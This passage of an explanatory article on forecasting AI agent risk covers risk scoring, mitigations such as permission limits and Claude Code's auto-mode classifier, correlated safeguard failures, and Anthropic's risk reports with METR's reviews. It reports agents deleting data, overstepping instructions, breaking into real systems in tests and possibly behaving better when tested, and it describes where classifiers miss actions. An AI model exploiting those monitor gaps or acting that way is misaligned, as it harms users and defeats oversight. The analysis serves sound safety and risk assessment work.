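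To separate such agents, the researchers had a language model check each task for broken rules, such as changing a booking without authorisation or charging the wrong amount. They gave a low-severity violation a weight of 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a high one 1. If a task had several violations, only the worst counted. They then averaged the weights over the tasks with violations, leaving out all the others, so the result doesn't depend on how often the agent breaks rules. Their safety score combines the two:

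safety = 1 − P(violation) × average weight of a violation

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models and found that the newest ones broke rules markedly less often in airline customer-service tasks. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, and high-severity violations were rare. They keep the safety score out of their overall reliability score because an agent that is safe 99% of the time and catastrophic 1% of the time could still have a good average.

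The safety score can hide the same problem, because the worst violation counts only four times as much as the mildest. An agent with low-severity violations in 10% of tasks scores 0.975, and so does an agent with high-severity violations in 2.5% of tasks. If a low-severity violation cost $2,000 and a high-severity one $400,000, the second agent's violations would cost 50 times as much. The published weights may be reasonable for comparing models, but a company should replace them with weights based on its own losses.

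Average severity can also rise when an agent improves. If the invented company eliminated all its recoverable deletions, the average loss per deletion would rise from $41,800 to $400,000, even though the expected loss for the year would fall from $209,000 to $200,000. Anyone who reports severity should therefore report the failure rate too.

### Why multiplying ranks can mislead

Many companies don't have dollar figures and combine ranks instead. In failure mode and effects analysis, a common method is to rank each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence (how often it happens) and detection (how hard it is to catch). The product of the three is the risk priority number, and the failure with the highest number gets attention first. Suppose the invented company's engineers choose these ranks:

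| Failure (invented ranks) | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Priority number | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 9 | 3 | 3 | 81 | $209,000 |
| Wrong file edit | 2 | 9 | 5 | 90 | $100,000 |

The priority numbers rank wrong edits above deletions, although deletions cost twice as much in total. The average deletion costs about 2,000 times as much as a wrong edit, but its severity rank is only 4.5 times as high. Wrong edits are 1,000 times as frequent, but their occurrence rank is only three times as high. The ranks shrink both differences by arbitrary amounts, so their product has no fixed relation to the loss.

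The detection rank puts wrong edits ahead of deletions. Without it, deletions would score 27 and wrong edits 18. Failures that are hard to catch often deserve extra attention because a late discovery costs more, but the $20 average for a wrong edit already includes the cost of finding it late.

Raising the occurrence rank of deletions from 3 to 4 would bring their score to 108 and put them first again. Two honest engineers could easily differ by one rank, given how much MIT's reviewers disagreed.

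The basic problem is that ranks only give an order. The engineers could relabel the ten severity levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512 without changing their order. Deletions would then score 256 × 3 × 3, or 2,304, and wrong edits would still score 90. Wolters Kluwer compares multiplying ranks to claiming that 70 degrees is twice as hot as 35. Its example is guidance from the UK's aviation regulator, where the scores make a "remote" and "hazardous" risk appear twice as great as an "improbable" and "major" one.

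This is simple to fix if each rank stands for a tenfold increase. Such ranks are logarithms, so they should be added. On this scale, a deletion has a severity of 4.6 and a frequency of 0.7, which add up to 5.3, while a wrong edit has 1.3 and 3.7, which add up to 5.0. Deletions correctly come first, because 10^5.3 is about 200,000 and 10^5 is 100,000.

### Cox's critique of risk matrices

A risk matrix is a table with likelihood on one side and severity on the other. Each cell has a rating, often a colour from green to red. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks (for example, less than 10%). One reason is that very different risks can share a cell, since a scale such as MIT FutureTech's rates losses of $11,000 and $900,000 as equally minor.

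A matrix can also put risks in the wrong order. Suppose a matrix counts a probability as high if it is above 50% and a loss as high if it is above $500,000, and rates a risk as medium if exactly one of the two is high and low if neither is. It would rate a 60% chance of losing $150,000 (an expected loss of $90,000) as medium, but a 40% chance of losing $350,000 (an expected loss of $140,000) as low.

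If a company's risks all follow this pattern, with the loss falling by $10,000 for every extra percentage point of probability, the matrix ranks every medium risk above every low one and is always wrong, whereas a coin toss would be right half the time. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" for some risks like these, where frequent failures are mild and rare ones severe. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's argument, notes that this pattern is quite common. The invented company's wrong edits and deletions follow it.

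People's rating habits also make risk matrices less precise. Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) cites an analysis in which 75% of responses on five-point scales were 3 or 4. If nearly all ratings are 3 or 4, a five-by-five matrix works more like a two-by-two one.

Risk matrices are still popular. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) criticises them but also lists their attractions: they are simple, their colours are easy to understand, and people can use them with little or no data. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, defends them as a way to get quick results in a workshop and to present information clearly. He also objects that the only table of consequences in Cox's paper is a poor example and that the paper has no table defining likelihoods in words.

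Better definitions would reduce disagreement about which cell a risk belongs in, but they would not fix the 60% and 40% example, where every number is exact and the ranking is still wrong. The point about workshops is stronger. A matrix can be good enough for sorting fifty possible failures into those that need a proper estimate and those that can wait, provided that nobody uses the colours to divide up a budget. Cox himself advises only that people use matrices with caution and explain the judgements behind them.

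Some harms may never have a convincing monetary estimate. Ziosi and colleagues note that discrimination and human rights violations are hard to capture in clear estimates of any kind, and that there are no relevant historical data on loss of control. For these harms, a carefully defined severity rank may be the best available measure.

For a loss that has a price, a company can define the matrix's cells with numerical ranges. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI accepts either a matrix with only verbal labels, such as "unlikely" and "high", or one with ranges of probability and damage. If the invented company reported a 30–50% chance of losing $300,000–$500,000 to an unrecoverable deletion, a reader could calculate an expected loss of between $90,000 and $250,000, which would be impossible from the labels alone.

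## How available mitigations change a forecast

The invented company's 39% chance of an unrecoverable deletion is based on the agent's permissions and the company's backups at the start of the year. Suppose the company could narrow those permissions and keep better backups. Before lowering the 39%, the forecaster has to find out whether those measures would be working when the agent next makes a mistake.

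### Four meanings of "available"

A vendor who says that protection against deletions is available may mean only that engineers know how to provide it. GovTech recommends controls for each of the 46 risks in its register, but a company that reads the register still has to implement them.

A known mitigation may also be impossible to buy or build in time. Regulators and AI developers broadly agree that companies should monitor agents as they work. However, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, argue that no mature infrastructure exists for monitoring agents at the scale of current use. One obstacle is that the software frameworks behind today's agents don't consistently produce the records that monitoring needs, according to Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings companies and researchers together.

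Even if a product includes a safeguard, users may have to switch it on. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compared six coding agents and checked whether each had a sandbox, which restricts the files that a command can touch. Three had one that users needed to enable, one had none, and two ran commands in a sandbox by default but offered to rerun failed commands outside it. Users also turn protections off. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 25% of interactive sessions with its coding agent start in a mode that skips permission prompts.

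A safeguard can be on and still do little about the failure being forecast. For example, a sandbox keeps an agent from reaching files outside it, but the agent can still delete the files inside.

A forecast should list the mitigations it assumes and give the risk both with and without them. The difference is how much the mitigations are expected to reduce the risk, and the figure without them applies if someone turns them off. In one case that Zhong and colleagues collected, a user disabled delete protection so that an agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

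A forecaster who doesn't know whether a measure will be in place can average the risks with and without it, weighted by the probability of each case. Suppose permission limits would cut the company's risk from 39% to 13%, and there is a 60% chance that the company will have them all year. The overall risk is 0.6 × 13% + 0.4 × 39%, or about 23%.

### Frequency, severity and detection

Narrowing an agent's permissions and asking a person to confirm irreversible actions make deletions rarer. Tested backups and rollback reduce the damage from each deletion but not the number of deletions.

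Detection helps only if it leads to a response in time. A monitor that checks commands before they run can prevent a deletion, but an alert one minute later could not have saved the PocketOS database, which was deleted in nine seconds. A late alert can still reduce the damage if it arrives before the company overwrites its last good backup. In the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell when, if ever, users noticed the harm, 83% noticed immediately, 10% later and 8% never.

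GovTech's register links each risk to controls. In *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) write that each control should reduce either the likelihood of a failure or its impact. They divide controls into three levels: mandatory, standard and best practice. For unintended deletion, the standard controls include denying write access unless the agent strictly needs it and requiring human approval for destructive changes.

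Khoo and colleagues' worked example is an agent that builds web apps for people who can't program. They rate deletion 3 out of 5 for impact, because the agent works only on a trial version of each app, and 4 out of 5 for likelihood, partly because of the Replit case. The imagined company addresses any risk that scores at least 3 on both, so it has to adopt the controls. The researchers also recommend assessing the residual risk afterwards, but they don't estimate how much risk each control removes, and they had not yet tested the framework empirically. The company could use the register to choose permission limits, but it would need its own tests to learn how many deletions those limits prevent.

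Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends stronger failure detection when the stakes are high, when actions are hard to reverse and when the agent's design gives it more freedom, for example through memory that lasts between sessions. Its examples of irreversible actions are making payments, sending messages and deleting or overwriting data.

Whether a deletion can be reversed depends on the deployment as much as on the action. A company with a tested backup can reverse most deletions, although a backup doesn't help with an email that has already been sent. According to the report, monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and a badly calibrated monitor may either overwhelm people with alerts or miss critical failures.

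### The invented company's residual risk

Suppose the new permission limits cover 80% of the company's tasks and stop 90% of the deletions that would otherwise happen in those tasks. If deletions are spread evenly over all tasks, the share that remains is

residual share = 1 − coverage × effectiveness = 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28

The company would then expect 28% of 5 deletions, or 1.4 a year. One in ten is still unrecoverable, so the expected number of unrecoverable deletions is 0.14 a year, and the chance of at least one is 13%. If better backups also cut the unrecoverable share from 10% to 1%, the expected number falls to 0.014 and the chance of at least one to about 1.4%.

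| Measures added (invented figures) | Deletions a year | Unrecoverable deletions a year | Chance of at least one unrecoverable | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0.5 | 39% | $209,000 |
| Permission limits | 1.4 | 0.14 | 13% | $58,500 |
| Better backups | 5 | 0.05 | 5% | $29,900 |
| Both | 1.4 | 0.014 | 1.4% | $8,400 |

The value of a mitigation depends on which others the company already has. Permission limits save about $150,000 a year on their own, but only about $21,500 if the company already has the better backups. A vendor who quotes the larger figure to a company with those backups overstates the benefit by a factor of about seven.

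Extending a mitigation to more tasks can reduce risk more than making it more effective where it already applies. Perfecting the limits on the tasks they already cover would leave 1 deletion a year, all from the uncovered tasks, while extending the existing limits to every task would leave 0.5.

The uncovered tasks may also be the most dangerous, since a company might exempt the tasks that need broad access. If the uncovered 20% of tasks caused half of all deletions, the limits would leave 55% of the risk instead of 28%. The chance of an unrecoverable deletion would then be 24% with the old backups. The forecaster should therefore measure coverage as a share of past deletions or near misses, if there are enough of them, rather than as a share of tasks.

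### Measured effects of ordinary safeguards

Many coding agents ask the user to approve risky commands. Anthropic's auto mode instead uses an AI classifier to approve or block them. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, a research company replaced one approval prompt in each session with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused these commands 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of them.

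The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They were not working on their own projects, so they may have cared less about the damage than real users would. But software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. The paper suggests showing in each prompt whether the user could undo the action, so that irreversible actions get a stronger warning.

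Asking users for approval less often might also help. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans its agent presents but only 3% of individual permission requests, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

The results for Claude Code's auto mode vary widely with the type of failure. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes tests of an earlier version on 52 real actions in which the agent overstepped its instructions, and on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. *Measuring the Permission Gate* reports an independent test on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as cleaning up old branches of code without saying exactly which ones.

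| Safeguard | Test | Share of dangerous actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 13.6% |
| Auto mode | The same commands | 89% |
| Auto mode, earlier version | 1,000 artificial data leaks | 94% |
| Auto mode, earlier version | 52 real cases of overstepping | 83% |
| Auto mode, earlier version | 142 risky actions on ambiguous requests | 19% |

The 83% comes from so few cases that the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 92%. The 19% is lower partly because the classifier didn't check every risky action. To save time, auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the project without a classifier check. The counts in BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* imply that only 91 of the 142 risky actions reached the classifier, which blocked 27 of them. The classifier therefore checked 64% of the risky actions (its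 coverage) and blocked 30% of those it checked (its effectiveness), which means it blocked 19% of all risky actions.

The invented company's deletions probably resemble the overstepping and ambiguous cases more than the clearly dangerous commands, so its forecaster could greatly underestimate the residual risk by using the 89% from the best-known test.

Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS, a file system that mitigates harm after the agent has acted. It holds an agent's changes in a temporary layer, shows the agent what each command did, and lets it undo mistakes before the user makes the changes permanent. They gave Claude Code 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly damaged files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 tasks and asked the user about the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and undid the damage in 8. In the other 3 it accepted the damage, but the user could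 still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS did not lower the success rate and cut requests for user input from 0.9 to 0.4 per task.

These projects had at most 41 lines of code, so the damage was easier to spot than in a large codebase. YoloFS protects only local files, so it would not have saved PocketOS's cloud database.

A safeguard's measured benefit also depends on the agent it protects. Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, tried to hijack agents with instructions hidden in the content they read. An automatic reviewer in OpenAI's Codex cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.0% to 5.8%. Across three Claude models, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded without the auto mode safeguard and none succeeded with it, so the test could show little benefit from auto mode. OpenAI had already released a new version of its reviewer by the time Anthropic published the results.

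### Layers that fail together

As with the steps of a causal model, two safeguards that each miss 10% of failures will together miss 1% only if they fail independently, as *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) discusses. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) criticizes the common practice of recommending layers of safeguards without saying how much a layer is worth.

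In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers would have caught 13.6% of those, or about 16, if their mistakes had been independent of auto mode's, but they caught 6. Adding human approval to auto mode would therefore have cut the number of missed commands by only about 5%, from 116 to 110.

Layers of defence can fail together, probably because some cases are hard for every layer. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) discusses an earlier study of seven defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules. Failures were positively correlated in all 15 measurable pairs of defences, and attacks got past the whole set more often than multiplying the individual failure rates predicted. Almost all of the correlation disappeared among attacks of similar difficulty. The study covered single prompts to a chatbot,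 so the effect could be larger or smaller for agents that take many steps.

Building layers separately doesn't guarantee independence either. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programs people had written independently failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by five coding agents using 23 models, and again found many shared failures.

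Designers can remove some of the shared causes that make an agent and its classifier fail together. Auto mode's classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations or the files it has read, so instructions hidden in a file can mislead the agent without reaching the classifier. But the agent and the classifier still read the same request from the user. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A vague request can easily lead the agent to make the same mistake.

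Reliability engineers often describe shared causes with a beta factor, the share of a layer's failures whose cause also defeats the other layers. Suppose two layers each miss 10% of failures and beta is 10%. Shared causes then defeat both layers 1% of the time, and separate causes coincide another 0.8% of the time (0.09 × 0.09). The total is 1.8%, compared with 1% if the layers failed independently. Shared causes matter more as the individual layers improve. If each layer misses only 1%, the total is about 0.11%, which is 11 times the 0.01% expected from independent layers.

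The invented company's estimate of 1.4% assumes that backups work equally well in every task. Suppose instead that every unrecoverable deletion comes from the 20% of tasks without permission limits, because the agent can also reach the backups in those tasks. The better backups still reduce unrecoverable deletions to 0.05 a year, but the permission limits don't prevent any of them. The chance of at least one in a year is then 5%, more than three times the original estimate. Agents can also reach the backups kept by some common recovery tools. For example, Zhong and colleagues note that Git, the usual tool for restoring old versions of code, keeps its history in an ordinary folder that the agent can delete.

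### Warnings that prompt a fix

Suppose the invented company reads the 39% forecast, immediately adds both measures and loses no data that year. That outcome is weak evidence that the forecaster exaggerated, because a year without an unrecoverable deletion had a 61% chance even with no new measures and about a 99% chance with both.

Mitigations can also make published test results outdated. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode and gave Anthropic examples of the attacks that had worked. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and its miss rate across the test attacks fell from 12% to 7%. A forecast of 12% for the improved version would have been too pessimistic, partly because the testing had helped Anthropic improve it.

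The company's risk could also rise again if the 1.4% forecast reassured it enough to give the agent broader permissions. People do seem to relax their supervision with experience. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they had not simply stopped watching.

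One remedy is to make the forecast conditional, giving 39% with no new measures, 13% with permission limits and 1.4% with both measures. The company then checks only the forecast whose condition came true. The drawback is that nobody observes what would have happened under the other conditions.

Near misses can partly fill this gap. If the limits work as expected, the company should find about 3.6 blocked deletions a year in its logs and 1.4 successful ones, for the original total of 5. As with deletions, each task should count only once, because a blocked agent may try another route. Even then, some of the blocked commands might have failed without the limits.

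Comparing users who have a safeguard with users who don't can mislead, because the two groups may be doing different work. Among Claude Code sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the mode itself may not explain the whole gap.

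A dated log of changes prevents arguments about which conditions applied. Pan and colleagues recommend treating each change to an AI system as a repair and comparing failures before and after it. If the invented company introduced its permission limits after three months, it would expect 1.25 deletions in those three months and 1.05 in the remaining nine. With the old backups, the chance of an unrecoverable deletion that year would be 21%.

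The log can record only the changes the company knows about, and a vendor may update a model or classifier without telling customers. The log also can't separate the effects of two changes made in the same week. Before-and-after comparisons are weak when failures are rare. Even if the permission limits did nothing, there would be a 29% chance of no deletions in the three months after the change.

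A staged rollout gives some teams the safeguard before others, so the two groups can be compared through the same model updates and busy periods. Random assignment makes the comparison fairer. When Anthropic made auto mode the default in August 2026, it started with individual and team plans and left it optional for enterprise customers. That approach limits the damage if something goes wrong, but the two groups of customers probably differ in many other ways.

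Staged rollouts also need enough failures to compare. If the invented company gave permission limits to a random half of its tasks for a year, it would expect 0.7 deletions in that half and 2.5 in the other. The protected half would still have a 23% chance of seeing at least as many deletions as the other. The company would also knowingly leave half its tasks exposed, which would be hard to justify once it had good evidence that the limits worked.

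## Stating how confident a forecast is

With permission limits in place, the invented company has a 13% chance of an unrecoverable deletion in a year. That figure is based on two deletions in 20,000 test tasks, but someone who saw only "13%" might assume it was based on two hundred deletions. Forecasters therefore need to state the strength of the evidence separately from the probability.

### Two forecasts of 1%

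Suppose a company estimates that an established agent and a new agent each have a 1% chance of failing at their next task. The estimate for the established agent is based on 100 failures in 10,000 tasks. The estimate for the new agent is an engineer's guess, about as reliable as an estimate based on 1 failure in 100 tasks.

Each agent then does 100 more tasks and fails at 3 of them. The established agent now has 103 failures in 10,100 tasks, so its forecast stays at about 1%. The new agent has the equivalent of 4 failures in 200, so its forecast doubles to 2%. When confidence in a probability is high, a little new evidence should hardly change it.

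Confidence doesn't affect a bet on the next task, but it matters for longer forecasts. The established agent has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 tasks. The new agent's chance is only about 50%, if a standard model (the beta distribution) describes the engineer's uncertainty. This is lower because the new agent's true failure rate is probably below 1%, and a small chance of a much higher rate raises the average to 1%. More testing is also far more useful for the new agent.

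### Scales for likelihood and confidence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, gives its authors two scales for stating how certain a finding is, described in its *Guidance Note for Lead Authors* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010). The likelihood scale uses words that stand for ranges of probability. The confidence scale runs from very low to very high and depends on how good the evidence is and how well it agrees.

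The panel's 2021 report on climate science stated both likelihood and confidence in its forecasts for the Atlantic currents that carry warm water north. It rated a weakening this century as "very likely", with high confidence in the decline but low confidence in its size. The panel had only medium confidence that the currents would not collapse abruptly before 2100.

US intelligence analysts follow Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), which also separates likelihood from confidence. It bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers could easily mistake "high confidence" for "high probability".

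The two organisations attach different numbers to the same words.

| Term | IPCC | ICD 203 |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not (IPCC), roughly even chance (ICD 203) | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |

The invented company's 13% is "unlikely" on the IPCC's scale and "very unlikely" on the intelligence scale. Its original 39% is "about as likely as not" on the IPCC's scale and "unlikely" on the intelligence scale.

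Without a scale, even people who agree on a word can mean different odds by it. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the CIA analyst Sherman Kent recalled that in 1951 his board agreed to call an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When he later asked the members what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Publishing a scale has a limited effect on how readers interpret its terms. In *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World*, Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) found that readers in 24 countries took the IPCC's terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. In *Verbal Probabilities* (2019), Wintle, Fraser and colleagues gave 924 people statements that used the ICD 203 terms. With no guide to the numbers, 32% of interpretations matched the official ranges. Printing the range beside the term raised that to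 66%, but putting it in a pop-up or a separate table made little difference.

### Anthropic's verbal ratings

Anthropic has published several risk reports that rate the chance of catastrophe in words.

| Report | Risk | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| February 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
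| February 2026 | Automated research | Very low |
| August 2026 | Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Low |
| August 2026 | Automated research | Low, with less confidence than before |

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), the first in the series, defined sabotage risk as the risk that a model's own misaligned actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Its summary calls this risk "very low" without giving a number. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), "very low" meant that the models posed no "significant risk", a term that is also undefined.

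Bowman and colleagues separately stated how confident they were in the supporting claims. They were "moderately confident" that Claude Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals and that it could not reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected.

The risk being rated has also changed slightly. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 included "more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations" among the possible causes of harm. The August 2026 report excludes honest mistakes, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

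Similar terms for risk are also easy to mix up. In June 2026 Anthropic corrected the summary of a document on its models Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which had described alignment risk as "low" when the body of the document described it as "very low". Outcomes so far could not have revealed the error, because the absence of a catastrophe is consistent with both ratings.

### The argument behind "low"

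Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) treats the risk from each type of misalignment as the product of three quantities: the chance that the misalignment exists, the harm it would cause, and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. But most of the inputs are given in words, and phrases like "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely to be mitigated" can't be multiplied.

One claim is that the models are "very unlikely" to have a severe, undiscovered tendency to misbehave across many situations. Four lines of evidence support this claim. Two make the tendency "unlikely" and two make it "somewhat unlikely". Suppose these terms mean 20% and 30%, and that a forecaster with no evidence would have said 50%. If the four lines are independent, together they lower the chance to about 1%. If they all repeat the same evidence, the chance stays near 20%.

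The report's lines of argument overlap. Much of the argument assumes that the models can't hide misbehaviour well, and Mowshowitz notes that the report concedes many other claims fail if that assumption is false. If the report gave numbers, readers could see how far Anthropic had allowed for the overlap.

Mowshowitz also found no strict definition separating "very low", "low" and "medium". Anthropic wrote that its arguments would probably still support "very low" for the overall risk, but it rated one part of that risk, deliberately engineered misalignment, as "low". These ratings are inconsistent even without strict definitions, because the overall risk can't be lower than the risk from one part.

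In a later document, Anthropic attributed the change in the overall rating to "increased uncertainty" after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. In the incidents Anthropic disclosed, Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems.

Uncertainty can be a sound reason to raise a risk rating. Suppose a forecaster was sure that the chance of a catastrophe was 1 in 10,000, and now thinks there is a 10% chance that the true figure is 1 in 100. The overall probability rises to about 1 in 900, roughly 11 times as high, although the forecaster still thinks 1 in 10,000 is the most likely figure. A rating of "low" doesn't show whether Anthropic reasoned this way or simply added a margin of caution, but separate ratings for likelihood and confidence would.

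The August report also retroactively raised the February risk rating for help with known chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the changes, links this revision to a misuse filter that had been missing from contractors' conversations for eleven months. The Next Web covers the gap in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

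In February, a protection already covered less of the traffic than Anthropic had assumed in its rating, and Anthropic didn't know. If the rating had come with a confidence level and a list of the safeguards that someone had checked, readers would have known that it could change in this way.

For automated research, the risk is that AI takes over most research in an important field, such as AI itself, and the resulting changes lead to catastrophe. Anthropic acknowledged that it had no probability for this. Its staff "do not have consensus on a specific likelihood", it wrote in the August report, as quoted by Mowshowitz. According to Webull, Anthropic also became less confident in its rating because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning that they no longer registered improvements in the models.

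### METR's reviews

METR has reviewed several of these reports from outside the company. In its review of the February 2026 sabotage report, METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible" but considered several of the supporting claims weak. It was mainly concerned that Claude Opus 4.6 might behave better when it could tell it was being tested. The company's alignment assessment had also missed some minor misbehaviour, which suggested that other misbehaviour had gone undetected.

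A conclusion can hold even when some of the claims supporting it are weak, because other evidence may support it. METR said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new capability demonstrations.

METR was much more critical of the February section on automated research. Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR found that the survey had too few respondents, coarse answer options and poor framing, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

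METR concluded that the section did not adequately support a rating of "very low", and that it would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the rating because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating any key field. A reader who compared only the ratings would not see that Anthropic and METR had quite different reasons for them.

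The value of an outside review also depends on what the reviewers could see and publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the report itself, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, although it redacted nothing. In November METR had much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration*, but it had to withhold most of the evidence it found most informative, so readers can't fully check the reasons for its stated confidence.

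### How much a quiet period should count

METR drew some confidence from weeks without a major incident. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, shows how much such a period is worth:

new odds that the model is dangerous = old odds × P(quiet if dangerous) ÷ P(quiet if safe)

Suppose a safe model never causes a major incident, and a forecaster initially puts the chance that a model is dangerous at 1%. The more likely a dangerous model would be to cause a major incident within five weeks, the more five weeks without one should lower that estimate.

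| What a dangerous model would do (invented figures) | Chance of five quiet weeks | New chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Cause an obvious incident with a 50% chance each week | 3% | 0.03% |
| Cause an incident with a 50% chance each week, which people notice in time 1 time in 20 | 88% | 0.88% |
| Cause an obvious incident about once in ten years | 99% | 0.99% |
| Wait for a better opportunity | 100% | 1% |

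A period without observed failures is strong evidence only against failures that would have been both frequent and visible. It is weaker evidence against sabotage, because a saboteur hides its work and the catastrophe could come much later. METR's inference is stronger for capabilities. If a model could automate a whole field of research, some of its many users would probably find out and talk about it, though a company might keep the discovery secret for commercial reasons.

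A later discovery showed that people can miss an incident for months. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems during a cybersecurity test. The model had been told it was in a simulation, but a configuration error had left the test connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) dates the discovery to August, about seven months later. The record was therefore missing this incident when METR reviewed the sabotage report.

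The incident is consistent with METR's statement because it happened in a test, not in public use, and was not a catastrophe. But it suggests that weeks without a reported incident provide little evidence about this type of failure. Anthropic had found three similar incidents in July, when it searched old transcripts after OpenAI disclosed a break-in by its own models. Rep. Casar's office notes in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest had gone undetected for roughly three months.

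A lack of known incidents is stronger evidence that none occurred if someone has searched for them. After the discovery of a fourth incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

If the scan had only a 47% chance of catching each incident, it would have caught all four about 5% of the time. Catching all four is reasonable evidence that the scan catches at least half of such incidents, but not that it catches nearly all of them. Even that conclusion may be too generous, because Anthropic knew what the four incidents looked like when it designed the scan. Its earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts with internet access, including the one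 that contained the fourth incident.

### Words, numbers and intervals

The best argument for using words instead of numbers is that sometimes nobody has a number reliable enough to report. If ten experts agree that a risk is low but their probabilities differ by a factor of 1,000, an average would look more precise than any of them thinks is justified. People may also repeat the figure without its caveats. A word can reflect evidence that is hard to quantify, such as a reviewer's unease about tests that a model can recognise, and a change from "very low" to "low" still shows readers that the assessed risk has risen.

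Even so, vagueness measurably reduces accuracy. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Friedman, Baker and colleagues rounded 888,328 forecasts of world events to the categories that verbal scales use. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate, so the forecasters' finer distinctions had contained real information. Most of the events resolved fairly soon, and precision may help less in forecasting an unprecedented catastrophe.

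Numbers also make disagreements easier to understand. Mowshowitz accepts many of Anthropic's claims about misalignment but would be inclined to call the risk "medium". Without numbers, readers can't easily tell whether he thinks a catastrophe is more probable than Anthropic does or just uses the word differently.

Giving a range with an estimate shows how uncertain it is. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as in an earlier period, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research is reached when AI doubles the pace. METR attributed most of the acceleration, but not necessarily all of it, to AI, so the range is consistent with the threshold having been crossed or not. This fits METR's *Review of the "Risks from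 automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which agreed that catastrophic risk was low in July but also found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, a possibility that a rating of "low" alone would not have shown.

*The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) found that a numerical range reduced readers' trust only slightly, while vague verbal warnings reduced it more. This may reassure some forecasters who worry that a wide interval will make them look incompetent.

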